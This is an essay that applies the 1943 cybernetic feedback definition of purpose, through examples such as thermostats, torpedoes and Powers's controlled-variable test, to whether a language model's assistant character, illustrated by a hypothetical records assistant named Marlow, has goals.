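# The cybernetic feedback criterion of purpose, applied to language model characters

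## Language model characters and the signals that reach them

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its founding papers, published by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow in 1943, proposed that behaviour is purposive when the remaining distance from a goal controls it. A heat-seeking missile meets this criterion and so, awkwardly, does a thermostat. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce text whose speakers also seem to have purposes. An assistant offers to find a document, looks in the wrong folder, apologises and looks again. By the 1943 criterion, whether that speaker has a purpose depends on how the results of its words come back to it, which is partly a matter of how the software around the model is built.

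### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it returns a probability for each item in a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words, or pieces of words). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the network again. Given "The kettle began to", a model might give "boil" a probability of 40% and "whistle" 30%. If the program picks "whistle", the next prediction starts from "The kettle began to whistle", which contains no record that "boil" was also possible. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

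At each round, the network takes in a text called the context, which contains the instructions, the user's messages and everything the model has produced so far. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so only the text differs from one round to the next. Engineers store intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them for the unchanged part of the text, but the stored numbers follow from the text and add no information to it.

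*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, passes a conversation to its model. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The context window limits the combined length of the model's input and output. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter one, and from then on the model receives the early part of the conversation only in condensed form.

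### How a character gets into the text

A character here is the speaker or actor that a model's text presents. The simplest way to get one is to give a model the beginning of a story to continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned only to predict text. Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the finished story, he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of who wants what.

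A dialogue works the same way. When a model is given a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", the most likely continuation is the sort of reply an assistant would give. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. The format matters a surprising amount. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting, the model continued it as data inside a programming notebook, producing neither a poem nor an assistant character.

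Most people meet characters that come from a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places at the start of the context. Suppose a housing association's system prompt names its assistant Marlow, puts it in charge of the association's records, asks for a brisk and polite manner, and describes a tool for searching the files. Every reply then continues a text that opens with that description. Keeling and Street (2026) note in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such descriptions can be as detailed as the operator likes.

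Training gives a model a character even when the prompt doesn't. After a first phase of plain text prediction, developers put models through post-training, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as usually including curated example conversations, reinforcement learning on human feedback, and training against a written specification. The result is a default character, the helpful AI assistant, and Marlow is presumably that character under another name. Training can also shape the default character indirectly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that further training on nothing but third-person stories about human characters could pass those characters' traits to the Assistant.

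Assigned personas shape the text that language model agents write. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) collected 145,090 posts and comments by agents with assigned personas and trained a classifier to identify which persona had written a text. Over the 43 personas with at least 25 texts, the classifier was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for guessing. On text from the Gemma model alone, it was right 50.8% of the time. But a classifier could score well by recognizing subject matter, such as a beekeeper persona's mentions of bees, so a high score is not evidence that anything keeps the model in character.

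*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more strictly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona. These traits could persist because each lapse leads to a correction in the next sentence. They could also persist simply because Marlow's description stays unchanged at the start of the context in every round.

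### Character, model and surrounding program

Suppose a user asks Marlow for the lease on 14 Elm Road. Software combines the system prompt, the description of the search tool and the user's message into a context and passes it to the model. The model outputs tokens that spell out a search request. It can't open files itself, so the software recognises the request, runs the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. Bolin explains that in Codex this repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, which the software treats as the end of the turn. The user sees Marlow look through the files and answer.

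Marlow is the character in this exchange. The model is the trained network that computes the probabilities of the next token, whoever is speaking. The surrounding program, which engineers often call a harness, feeds text to the model, runs the searches and determines when to stop.

The character, the model and the program can change separately. A new system prompt can make the same model play a sarcastic librarian. Without the search tool, the program loses its access to the files, but Marlow and the model remain. The model can also change while the character stays the same, even in the middle of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses systems that route some turns to a standard model and others to a reasoning model. Everyday speech obscures these distinctions because "Claude" can mean any of the three. Marks and colleagues reserve "the Assistant" for the character and "AI assistants"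 for the deployed systems. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, says that users are in an important sense talking to a character in an AI-generated story.

Some philosophers doubt that such a character exists. Jonathan Birch, whose argument Keeling and Street set out, points out that ten exchanges in one conversation may run in ten different data centres, connected only by the written record. He concludes that the persisting companion is an illusion. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges between user and model, that the context records it, and that several models can sustain it in turn. The feedback criterion can be applied without settling this dispute, because both sides accept that the written record runs through the whole conversation. A feedback loop that passes through Marlow therefore has to pass through that record.

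### The model as a rule

The three-way division draws heavily on the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives a short academic statement of it. On this view, a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, and the things its text presents are simulacra. Simulacra needn't be agents. In the paper's example, a prompt for a description of a forest yields sunlight and a stream, while a prompt for a persuasive speech on recycling yields a speaker advocating a cause.

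The model is then like the rule in Conway's Game of Life, and characters are among the things the rule produces. The rule switches the cells of a grid on or off according to their neighbours, and some arrangements of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. The rule applies equally to gliders and to patterns that die out, and nothing in it favours any destination for a glider. Similarly, Bereska and Gavves observe that a text predictor can continue a hero's story by inventing enemies for him, which helps the prediction but harms the hero. They quote a more general thesis from janus, that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursued with any degree of skill.

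Training pushes the model toward accurate prediction, which may require that Marlow fail to find the lease if the text so far makes failure likely. One therefore can't infer Marlow's goals from the model's training objective, or the objective from Marlow's goals.

It is unsettled how far the view applies to present-day assistants. Bereska and Gavves restrict it to models trained only on prediction, and regard reinforcement learning from human feedback as creating an agent on top of the predictor. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of positions, from one where the model is a neutral engine and the character has all the agency to one where the model has alien aims of its own and uses the character as a mask. They say they are unsure, and add that there is no well-established definition of agency or goal-directed behaviour. The lack of a definition is a reason to try the 1943 criterion because,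 whatever its faults, one can check a system against it part by part.

### The parts of a thermostat's loop

A thermostat is the standard small example. Someone sets it to 20°C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the difference between that reading and 20 controls a switch on the heater. If the room is at 18, the heater comes on, and when the room reaches 20, it goes off. Psych Web's *Negative feedback* calls the two quantities being compared the present state and the goal state, and the part that acts the effector. The difference between the two states is the error.

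If someone opens a window in January, the room cools, the error grows and the heater runs for longer. The thermostat doesn't need to detect the window, because its sensor registers the drop in temperature. Engineers call an outside influence like the open window a disturbance, and they call the quantity that the loop holds steady against it, here the temperature, the controlled variable. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the causal pattern as a circle in which an action has an effect, and the effect brings about a new action that reduces the error of the next effect. This is negative feedback. "Negative" means that the change opposes the error, not that anyone disapproves.

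In a feedback loop, the result of an action comes back, something compares it with a goal state, and the comparison changes the next action to reduce the error. A heater that runs on a timer from six to eight every morning has no such loop. It may keep the room at 20 degrees on most days, but if someone opens a window the room gets cold, because no signal from the room reaches the heater. A thermometer wired to a logbook senses the temperature, but it has no loop either, because its readings don't affect the heating.

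Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, gives the case of a ship under automatic steering, where the angle between the set course and the compass course turns the rudder so as to reduce that angle. He also works out what feedback buys. Let a motor multiply its input by A, and let the system subtract a fraction λ of the output from the incoming signal X before that signal reaches the motor. The output is then

A·X / (1 + λA).

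With λ = 1, if the motor weakens from A = 100 to A = 50, the output without feedback falls by half. With feedback it falls by about one per cent, from about 0.990·X to about 0.980·X. Performance is now nearly independent of the condition of the motor, and an observer can look for that independence from the outside, in a ship or in a conversation. Wiener's A can also stand for operations more complicated than multiplication, and in those cases feedback that is too strong sends the system into growing swings.

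### Three ways back to the character

What Marlow puts out can return to the context by three channels.

The shortest feedback path runs through Marlow's own earlier text. If the reply so far reads "The lease began in March 2018", those words are in the context when the model produces the next token, and they change the probabilities of everything after them. The reply might build on the date, or it might go on "sorry, that should be 2019". No outside signal is needed, because the model produces both the statement and whatever follows it.

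A user's reply is a slower signal, and it comes from a person. In Bolin's example, Codex has added a diagram to a file, and the user answers that it isn't bad but lacks the bike shed. The program appends the earlier assistant message and the user's complaint to the context for the next turn. Marlow's user may write that this is the lease for number 40, or may write nothing and ask a colleague instead, in which case no signal comes back.

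The last channel is a tool's result. Marlow's search for "Elm Road lease" finds no matches, the program appends that result, and the model's next request may try "Elm Rd". Here the association's files determine the result, whatever Marlow or the user believes about them.

The role labels in a context don't reliably show which channel a piece of text came through. For example, before the user types anything, Codex inserts a message under the user's role that gives the current folder and the type of command line in use. Anyone tracing a feedback loop therefore has to find out what caused each piece of text to appear.

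All three channels return a signal, but so does the thermometer with its logbook, and a returning signal only makes a loop possible. For Marlow's own sentences, the user's complaint and the empty search result, we still need to find out whether anything compares the signal with a goal state, and whether the comparison moves the next output closer to that state. If one of these turns out to be a loop that corrects toward a goal, the goal might be Marlow's, or it might belong to the model, the program or the people who use and run them.

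## The 1943 definition of purpose as behaviour controlled by its error

The feedback criterion goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which sorts everything an object can do into classes, uses the same classes for animals and machines, and includes purpose among them. The classes are simple enough to apply to Marlow, though some apply badly.

### The wartime problem behind the paper

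Early in the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow worked on the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener reasoned that a pilot under fire would swerve, but only within limits, because too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious and a plane takes time to respond to its controls. The plane's recent path should therefore help predict where it would go next. They designed a predictor, a machine that worked out the statistics of one plane's track and extrapolated from them.

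In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison explains that Wiener's calculation made no distinction between pilot and plane. If the track rocked from side to side every two seconds, the cause could be the pilot, a design fault or the wind. Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs, and later treated the gunner on his own side the same way. Galison says the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1943 paper, nevertheless traces the paper's central idea to this unsuccessful project. The idea is that a purposeful system acts to shrink the gap between the present state of affairs and the intended one.

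### Output, input and nothing inside

The black box became a general method in which an observer picks an object, separates it in thought from its surroundings, and studies its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. The observer ignores what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the study of those matters functional analysis and set it aside.

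Under this method, behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a stone rolling downhill behaves. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that so broad a term would be useless without subdivisions, and most of the rest of the paper sets them out. A torpedo is mostly metal and a cat largely protein, but the broad definition allows both to be described in the same terms.

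The first division is between active and passive behaviour. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy in its output. It is passive when that energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown ball, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a bird soaring on moving air. Stored energy counts as the object's own, so a battery-powered torpedo's behaviour is active no matter who charged the battery.

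The scheme subdivides only active behaviour, so, oddly, nobody using it can ask whether the soaring bird, which it classes as passive, is heading for its nest. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, a modern commentary, first calls the soaring passive and later calls it active but purposeless. The slip is understandable, because the scheme makes whether a movement has an aim depend on where it gets its energy, and these are separate questions.

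### Purposeful and random behaviour

Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event, as when a torpedo touches a hull. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random.

The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves much to the observer's judgement, and Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition is vague and largely meaningless as a test one could carry out. They keep the concept because of voluntary action. They call it a physiological fact that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the drinking, not the particular muscle contractions. They also use this to explain why experimental physiologists had failed to produce voluntary acts by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, since the stimulation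 sets off the pathways to the muscles but not a purpose. The philosopher Taylor attacked the definition in 1950 in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*.

This defence fits poorly with the method, which was supposed to leave out internal matters such as what a person selects. Gaian Systems likewise observes that the argument has to move from behaviour to function to bring purpose into focus. So an observer of inputs and outputs couldn't establish the 1943 paper's clearest case of purpose without help from the person drinking.

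Rosenblueth and colleagues offer a roulette wheel, a clock and a gun as counterexamples to the view that all machines are purposeful. Casinos want a roulette wheel because its results have no aim. A clock moves in an orderly way and was designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can serve its user's purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to the way it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because reaching the target is part of its own performance. Engineers called such machines servomechanisms.

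The clock's designer and the gun's user both have purposes, but the machines do not acquire them. Likewise, a housing association's purpose in setting up Marlow is not evidence that Marlow has one.

The paper does not mention thermostats. Its purposeful machines all pursue a target. The definition fits them better than it fits a heater, because a temperature of 20°C is hardly another object or event to reach.

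### Two senses of feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* divides purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback behaviour. It notes that engineers use "feed-back" in two senses. In the broad sense, part of a machine's output energy returns to it as input, as in an electrical amplifier. The paper calls this feedback positive because the returning part has the same sign as the original input, and so adds to it without correcting anything. But not all amplifiers work this way. McCulloch and Pitts write in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that engineers had been using amplifiers with inverse feedback since about 1934.

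The sense of feedback that matters for purpose is the narrow one, negative feedback, in which the margin of error controls the object's behaviour. "Signals from the goal" restrict outputs that would otherwise carry the object past the goal.

In the paper's cases, the goal is usually an object in the world that gives off signals, which Gaian Systems takes to be light that the target emits or reflects, or the sound of its motion. Finding the error takes a comparison as well as a signal. A torpedo homing on a ship's sound has to compare the direction of the sound with its own heading, much as Wiener's automatically steered ship compares two courses.

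A thermostat's signal, by contrast, comes from the room and not from its goal, which is a setting on the device. The closing pages of the 1943 paper give a better formula that covers both machines, defining the error as the difference between the object's state at any time and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This definition still depends on an observer's interpretation.

### The striking snake

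Rosenblueth and colleagues name a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but then write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." If that is right, the class should be empty.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives three examples of purposeful behaviour in which no signal from the goal alters the movement once it has begun. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the movement is over. The third example is a machine set to run into a luminous object although it is insensitive to light.

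Part of the conflict is about timing. The general claim requires signals from the goal only "at some time", whereas non-feedback behaviour lacks them while it is under way. The snake saw the frog before it struck. Its behaviour therefore belongs to the feedback class if the observer counts the whole hunt, including the turn of the head beforehand and perhaps a second strike after a miss, but to the non-feedback class if the observer counts only the strike, which no signals from the frog guide.

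This doesn't help with the machine that can't detect light, because any signals from the luminous object went to the person who aimed the machine. If that person's eyesight counts as the machine's feedback, then an aimed gun has feedback too, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow have already denied that a gun's performance has a goal.

The other way to resolve this is to distinguish "purposeful" from "teleological", which the paper reserves for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A strike can then be purposeful without being teleological. Readers soon lost this distinction. McCulloch and Pitts treat the two words as synonyms when they summarise the paper as having concluded that purposeful, or teleological, behaviour is controlled by negative feedback.

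The feedback criterion is this merged version, on which behaviour is purposive if and only if negative feedback toward a goal state controls it. It is stricter than the 1943 text because it excludes a snake's strike, which feedback does not guide once the strike has begun. Whether behaviour is purposive then depends on whether the error changes what happens next, rather than on how an observer may interpret the behaviour.

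### Feedback that overshoots

Continuous feedback works better than a strike made without feedback, especially if the goal moves, but it can also fail in a way that such a strike can't. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light by the light's direction and intensity. When the light moves to one side, the machine turns after it and swings much too far. This produces a stronger stimulus, which turns the machine back the other way, and it overshoots again. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that such feedback has too little damping to weaken each correction, and that it becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. McCulloch and Pitts write that the disease of negative feedbacks is "that they cease to be negative", which happens when a disturbance returns around the loop at least as large as it began.

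Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, behave in a very similar way. Such a patient seems to have no motor trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

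According to Wiener, he and Bigelow had already decided that feedback was extremely important in voluntary action. They reasoned that too much of it should produce a recognisable illness, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot and oscillate uncontrollably when they try to pick something up. He answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor. The three men then wrote their paper.

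This is decent evidence that some voluntary movement runs on feedback, because the idea led Wiener and Bigelow to ask the question before they knew the answer. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the cerebellum, which rests on a similarity between two wobbles. Wiener also describes the opposite case. In tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis, the nerves that carry signals about limb position more or less fail, and the patient can't pick up a pencil without a substitute such as sight. He concludes that some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities are circular processes that go out through the muscles and return through the senses. Such a process isn't contained wholly within the organ that seems to control it.

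### Orders of prediction

Feedback behaviour divides further by whether it extrapolates. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, since the cat predicts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both target and stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still.

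"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that an object can predict only if it can distinguish at least two coordinates, time and one dimension of space. On this account, a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, because scent gives it only distance. An object's internal organisation can also limit prediction. The paper suggests that a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably can't manage predictions of the third or fourth order, and that this might be one of the things that separate people from other mammals. It offers no experiment to support this.

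The thrown stone is hard to fit into the scheme. The scheme treats prediction as a kind of feedback behaviour, yet nothing can correct a stone after it leaves the hand, just as nothing can correct a snake's strike once it begins. A defender of the scheme could reply that the behaving object is the thrower, who tracks the target until he lets go. But the snake also watches the frog until it strikes, and its strike is classed as non-feedback behaviour. The two cases differ in how long the signals continue before correction becomes impossible, which is a matter of degree. An anti-aircraft shell is the extreme case, because it flies for twenty seconds without correction, and this is why Wiener needed a predictor.

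### Removing causes from the future

Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation in 1943. Rosenblueth and colleagues blame this on people mistaking a purpose for a cause that comes later than its effect, as if the ship's sinking had steered the torpedo. Scientists rightly rejected such causes, but they also discarded the useful concept of purpose.

The definition by error does not require a future event to affect the present. At each moment the torpedo turns because of its current heading and a signal that has already reached it. Even if the ship escapes and the sinking never happens, every turn the torpedo made has the same explanation. The goal enters that explanation only as one of the two terms whose difference is the current error. McCulloch and Pitts make much the same point in discussing Aristotle, for whom the bird is the end of the process in the egg.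 They say that the future does not operate to alter the present.

The 1943 paper discusses causality only briefly. It declares the subject beyond its scope, calls purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and contrasts teleology with non-teleology, not with determinism. A torpedo can therefore be both fully determined and teleological. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who took part in the early cybernetics conferences, later called the paper a solution to the problem of purpose, in an interview that Gaian Systems quotes. That is generous, because although the paper shows how a system can move toward an end without the end acting on it, it doesn't explain how a particular final state becomes the system's goal, beyond an observer interpreting it as one. Hardly anyone would dispute that interpretation for a torpedo.

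### Marlow in the classification

In comparing machines with living things, Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that no machine then available could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary. They meant this as an example of a narrow class of behaviour that might belong only to organisms, while machines and organisms shared the broad classes. Language models now do much work of that kind, so the broad classes ought to apply to them. In the earlier example of Marlow's search for the Elm Road lease, suppose Marlow finds the file on the second attempt.

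Marlow's behaviour can easily be interpreted as directed to a goal. The final condition is that the lease appears in the conversation, and Marlow's messages read like those of someone trying to bring that about. But this test is too easy to pass, because a reader can interpret a detective in a printed novel the same way, even though nothing that happens to the reader changes the detective's next move.

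The running system is active, because electricity powers the computers and the user's message triggers the reply without supplying its energy. Marlow, considered apart from the computers, supplies no energy. At best it resembles the soaring bird, which controls energy that stays outside it. The strict scheme would then class Marlow as passive, and the question of purpose would not arise.

That seems a poor reason to stop. On a ship with a steam steering engine, the helmsman's wheel only controls the valves, and the energy that moves the rudder doesn't come from him either. McCulloch and Pitts consider energy irrelevant to such circuits because what circulates in them is information. If they are right, one can drop the energy test for Marlow and still apply the feedback test.

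The object is harder to identify, and the method can't start without one. If the object is the model during a single round, nothing comes back before the round is over, so each token is like a snake's strike. If the object is the model together with the surrounding program for a whole turn, Marlow's earlier sentences are internal to it, and the input consists of the user's messages and the search results. If the object is Marlow, the input looks much the same, but nobody can separate Marlow from its surroundings the way one can lift a torpedo out of the water. The choice of boundary therefore also determines whether Marlow's own text counts as a signal from outside.

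Wiener treated the pilot and the plane as a single system. A user who sees only messages can likewise treat everything that produces them as one system and call it Marlow. This may show whether the whole system has a purpose, but it doesn't help determine whether that purpose belongs to the character or to some other part. Similarly, Wiener's statistics couldn't be used to distinguish the effects of a nervous pilot from those of a gust of wind.

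In the 1943 paper, prediction concerns the future path of a goal, so predicting the next token does not qualify. An assistant that expected the user to ask next about renewing the lease, and also fetched the renewal terms, would come closer. But the paper's orders of prediction are defined by the number of paths in space and time, and a conversation has no obvious spatial axis.

The last question is what sends signals from the goal. A lease in a folder sends none. When the search tool reports no matches, the system can detect that it hasn't reached the goal, but an empty result gives no direction, whereas the machine in the 1943 paper's example could also use the light to find which way to turn. A user who writes that this is the lease for number 40 supplies more information. When Marlow writes "sorry, that should be 2019" in the middle of a reply, possibly no signal has come from the lease.

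It is harder to identify a part of Marlow that compares a search result with the user's request than the part of a torpedo that compares the signal with the heading. The 1943 method doesn't require identifying one. An observer can alter what comes back to Marlow, for instance by making the search return the wrong lease, and then check whether the next output corrects the mismatch.

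## Finding the goal: disturbance tests, failed goals and goals that do not exist

Error is distance from a goal state, so an observer has to identify that state before applying the feedback criterion. This is easy when a torpedo hits a ship. If the torpedo runs out of fuel in open water, the observer has only its wandering track, which is consistent with many destinations. Conversations with Marlow will often end similarly, with the user logging off before the lease turns up. An observer therefore needs a way to identify a system's goal without waiting for the system to reach it.

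### Systems that never succeed

After 1943, several philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour by its pattern. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) calls this approach system-property theory. On this theory, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon's behaviour has both properties if the falcon can reach its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves. The definitions mention only causes and effects, so they don't presuppose the idea of a purpose.

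An observer learns all this from successes. Someone watches falcons catch prey many times, by many routes, and concludes that catching prey is their goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen therefore called these "trial and success" theories. But a great deal of goal-directed behaviour fails, and some of it always fails. The light-seeking machine in the 1943 paper, whose swings grow until it misses the light, may miss on every run. Tugby asks what distinguishes such a machine from one that has no goal, and calls this the problem of failure.

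The feedback criterion handles failed goals somewhat better, because it concerns how the error affects the next action, not whether the system reaches its goal. The machine that misses its light still turns toward it each time. But this only helps an observer who already knows that the light is the goal.

### The cat at the mousehole

If the theorist drops the requirement of success, then whenever a system fails, indefinitely many goals are consistent with what the observer sees. Israel Scheffler, in a 1963 book that Tugby quotes, called this the difficulty of multiple goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behavior fits the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird as well as the hypothesis that it is trying to catch a mouse.

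System-property theorists can't explain the cat's goal by saying that it intends to catch a mouse, because an intention is itself a state directed at a goal, and they wanted to explain goals in other terms. Appealing to a designer's intention has the same defect and can also give the wrong result. What a weapon steers toward depends on how it works, and Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to home on innocent people although its designer meant nothing of the kind.

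Another answer, which Adams explored in 1979 and Faber in 1986, is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and that this representation fixes the goal even if the system never reaches it. Tugby objects that simple systems can hardly have inner representations. This objection is less of a problem for Marlow than for a thermostat, because Marlow's system prompt can state the goal in plain English. But a sentence in the context fixes a goal only if it affects how the system responds to errors. A notice on a boiler room wall that reads "keep at 20 degrees" also states a goal, but it doesn't fix the boiler's goal, because the boiler would run the same without it.

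### Goals that do not exist

A cat may crouch at a mousehole even if no mouse has ever lived behind the wall, and a prospector can dig for years in a hill that contains no gold. This is awkward for the 1943 paper, which explains teleological behaviour by signals from the goal, because a goal that doesn't exist can't send signals.

The difficulty is acute for a fictional detective. Suppose someone asks a model for a mystery in which an Inspector Hale hunts the person who poisoned Lady Arden. No real poisoner exists to leave evidence. In a printed novel, the author has usually decided who did it, but when a model produces a story one token at a time, the culprit may still be undecided when Hale starts asking questions. In that case, there is no fact about how far he is from the truth. If he accuses the gardener in chapter nine, the model can go on to make the gardener guilty, so the accusation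 itself can help determine who the culprit is.

Part of the criterion can be kept by using the other formula in the 1943 paper, which defines the error as the difference between the system's present state and a final state. For example, a thermostat might be set to 40°C in a house that its heater can't warm past 25°C. The house will never be at 40°C, but when it is at 25°C the error is 15 degrees, which keeps the heater on. On this formula, the goal can be just a value to compare against, but the variable that the system senses, here the room's temperature, must exist.

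The system that produces Hale could sense the clues already on the page, because they are in its context. It could compare the current suspect with those clues and drop the suspect when they clash. That would give it a real variable and a real error, but its goal would be a consistent story, whereas catching the poisoner is the goal that the plot gives Hale. An observer could test whether anything corrects toward consistency by adding a clue that clears the gardener.

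### What the cat would have done

When we slip in a clue, we are asking what would happen in circumstances that haven't arisen. Woodfield recognized in 1976 that theories of goal-directedness need to consider such cases. Even if no mouse appears, the fact that a cat would have chased one could be what makes catching a mouse its goal. Tugby agrees that this counterfactual account is probably the theory's best chance, but he doesn't think the chance is high. Philosophers have tried to explain dispositions such as fragility in the same way, and the counterexamples to those explanations also apply here.

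On the simplest version, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would persistently catch a mouse were one to appear. But if the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would turn to the salmon and not catch the mouse, even though catching a mouse was its goal all along. The case is modelled on one by the philosopher C. B. Martin, who imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if anyone tested it. Philosophers call such interference a fink.

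David Lewis proposed repairing the analysis of dispositions by considering only cases where the thing keeps the relevant inner state for long enough. For the cat, we would hold its psychology fixed while the mouse appears, which excludes the case with the salmon. But some interference prevents the behavior without changing the inner state. A uranium pile above its critical mass is disposed to a runaway chain reaction, and boron rods prevent one by absorbing radiation without changing the uranium. Similarly, a hawk may keep its goal of killing prey but miss every time because odd shadows confuse it.

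The counterfactual account can also credit a system with goals that it lacks. Scheffler pointed out that a cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by this standard it is crouching there to get cream. Lewis gave a parallel example about fragility. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if striking it made a man who hated the noise rush in and tear it apart.

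Adding that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle prevented it requires a definition of "obstacle". A list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is also true of a brick, which would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of certain complex systems, a kind of power. The counterfactuals are then true because the system has the power, but the power doesn't consist in them. Since a power can exist without ever showing itself, failure to reach a goal is no longer puzzling, though Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be. Even for an observer who doesn't accept the metaphysics, if the counterfactuals are symptoms of a goal and not its definition, they can sometimes mislead and still be good evidence.

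### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, a physicist and engineer who applied control theory to psychology, turned the question of what a system would do into an experiment. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) starts from the idea that a control system controls what it senses and varies its actions as needed. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, illustrates this with a car's cruise control, which corrects for hills, headwinds and heavy trailers that it can't detect. Its fuel use goes up and down while the speed hardly changes. An observer who wants to find the goal should therefore look for something that stays steadier than expected, given the disturbances acting on it.

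The test for the controlled variable runs as follows.

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling, and define it well enough to measure it.
2. Disturb that variable.
3. Work out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare this prediction with what happens. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the system isn't controlling it, and the observer has to guess again.
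5. If it moves much less, cut the channel through which the system could sense it, and disturb it again. If the system was controlling the variable, the correction should stop.

Powers tried this on people at a screen. Four short bars, called cursors, moved up and down side by side, each under its own random disturbance. The subject held a single handle, which pushed two of the cursors one way and the other two the opposite way. Powers asked the subject to pick any cursor and hold it steady. Every movement of the handle affected all four cursors, so an observer who watched only the hand would learn little about which one the subject had picked, as with the goal of Scheffler's cat.

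Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the handle's movements had nothing to do with that cursor's disturbance, and compared this with how much it did vary. He scored the result so that zero meant no control and negative numbers meant the subject's behaviour steadied the cursor. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored close to zero in ten-minute runs but ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs, so a brief observation can mislead. When he covered the chosen cursor with cardboard, the subject stopped controlling it, but covering the other three made no difference.

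These experiments also show why ordinary observation misses the goal. The handle's position typically correlated below 0.1 with the variable under control and above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see. Someone looking for what the subject was responding to would have dismissed the cursor as irrelevant.

The subject could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two cursors or the straightness of a line through three of them. Powers counted sixteen such possibilities on this screen. The subject could control only one at a time, because the handle moved in only one dimension, and which one depended on what the subject attended to. The test can only reject bad guesses that the observer supplies, so an observer who never thinks of the gap between cursors one and four will never discover that the subject is controlling it.

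*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes a good guess that failed. Some researchers thought that fielders catch a fly ball by running so that its path looks straight to them. Shaffer and colleagues tested this by having people catch Frisbees, whose irregular flight disturbs that path. The path came out crooked, which showed that the fielders weren't keeping it straight, so the researchers had to look for another variable.

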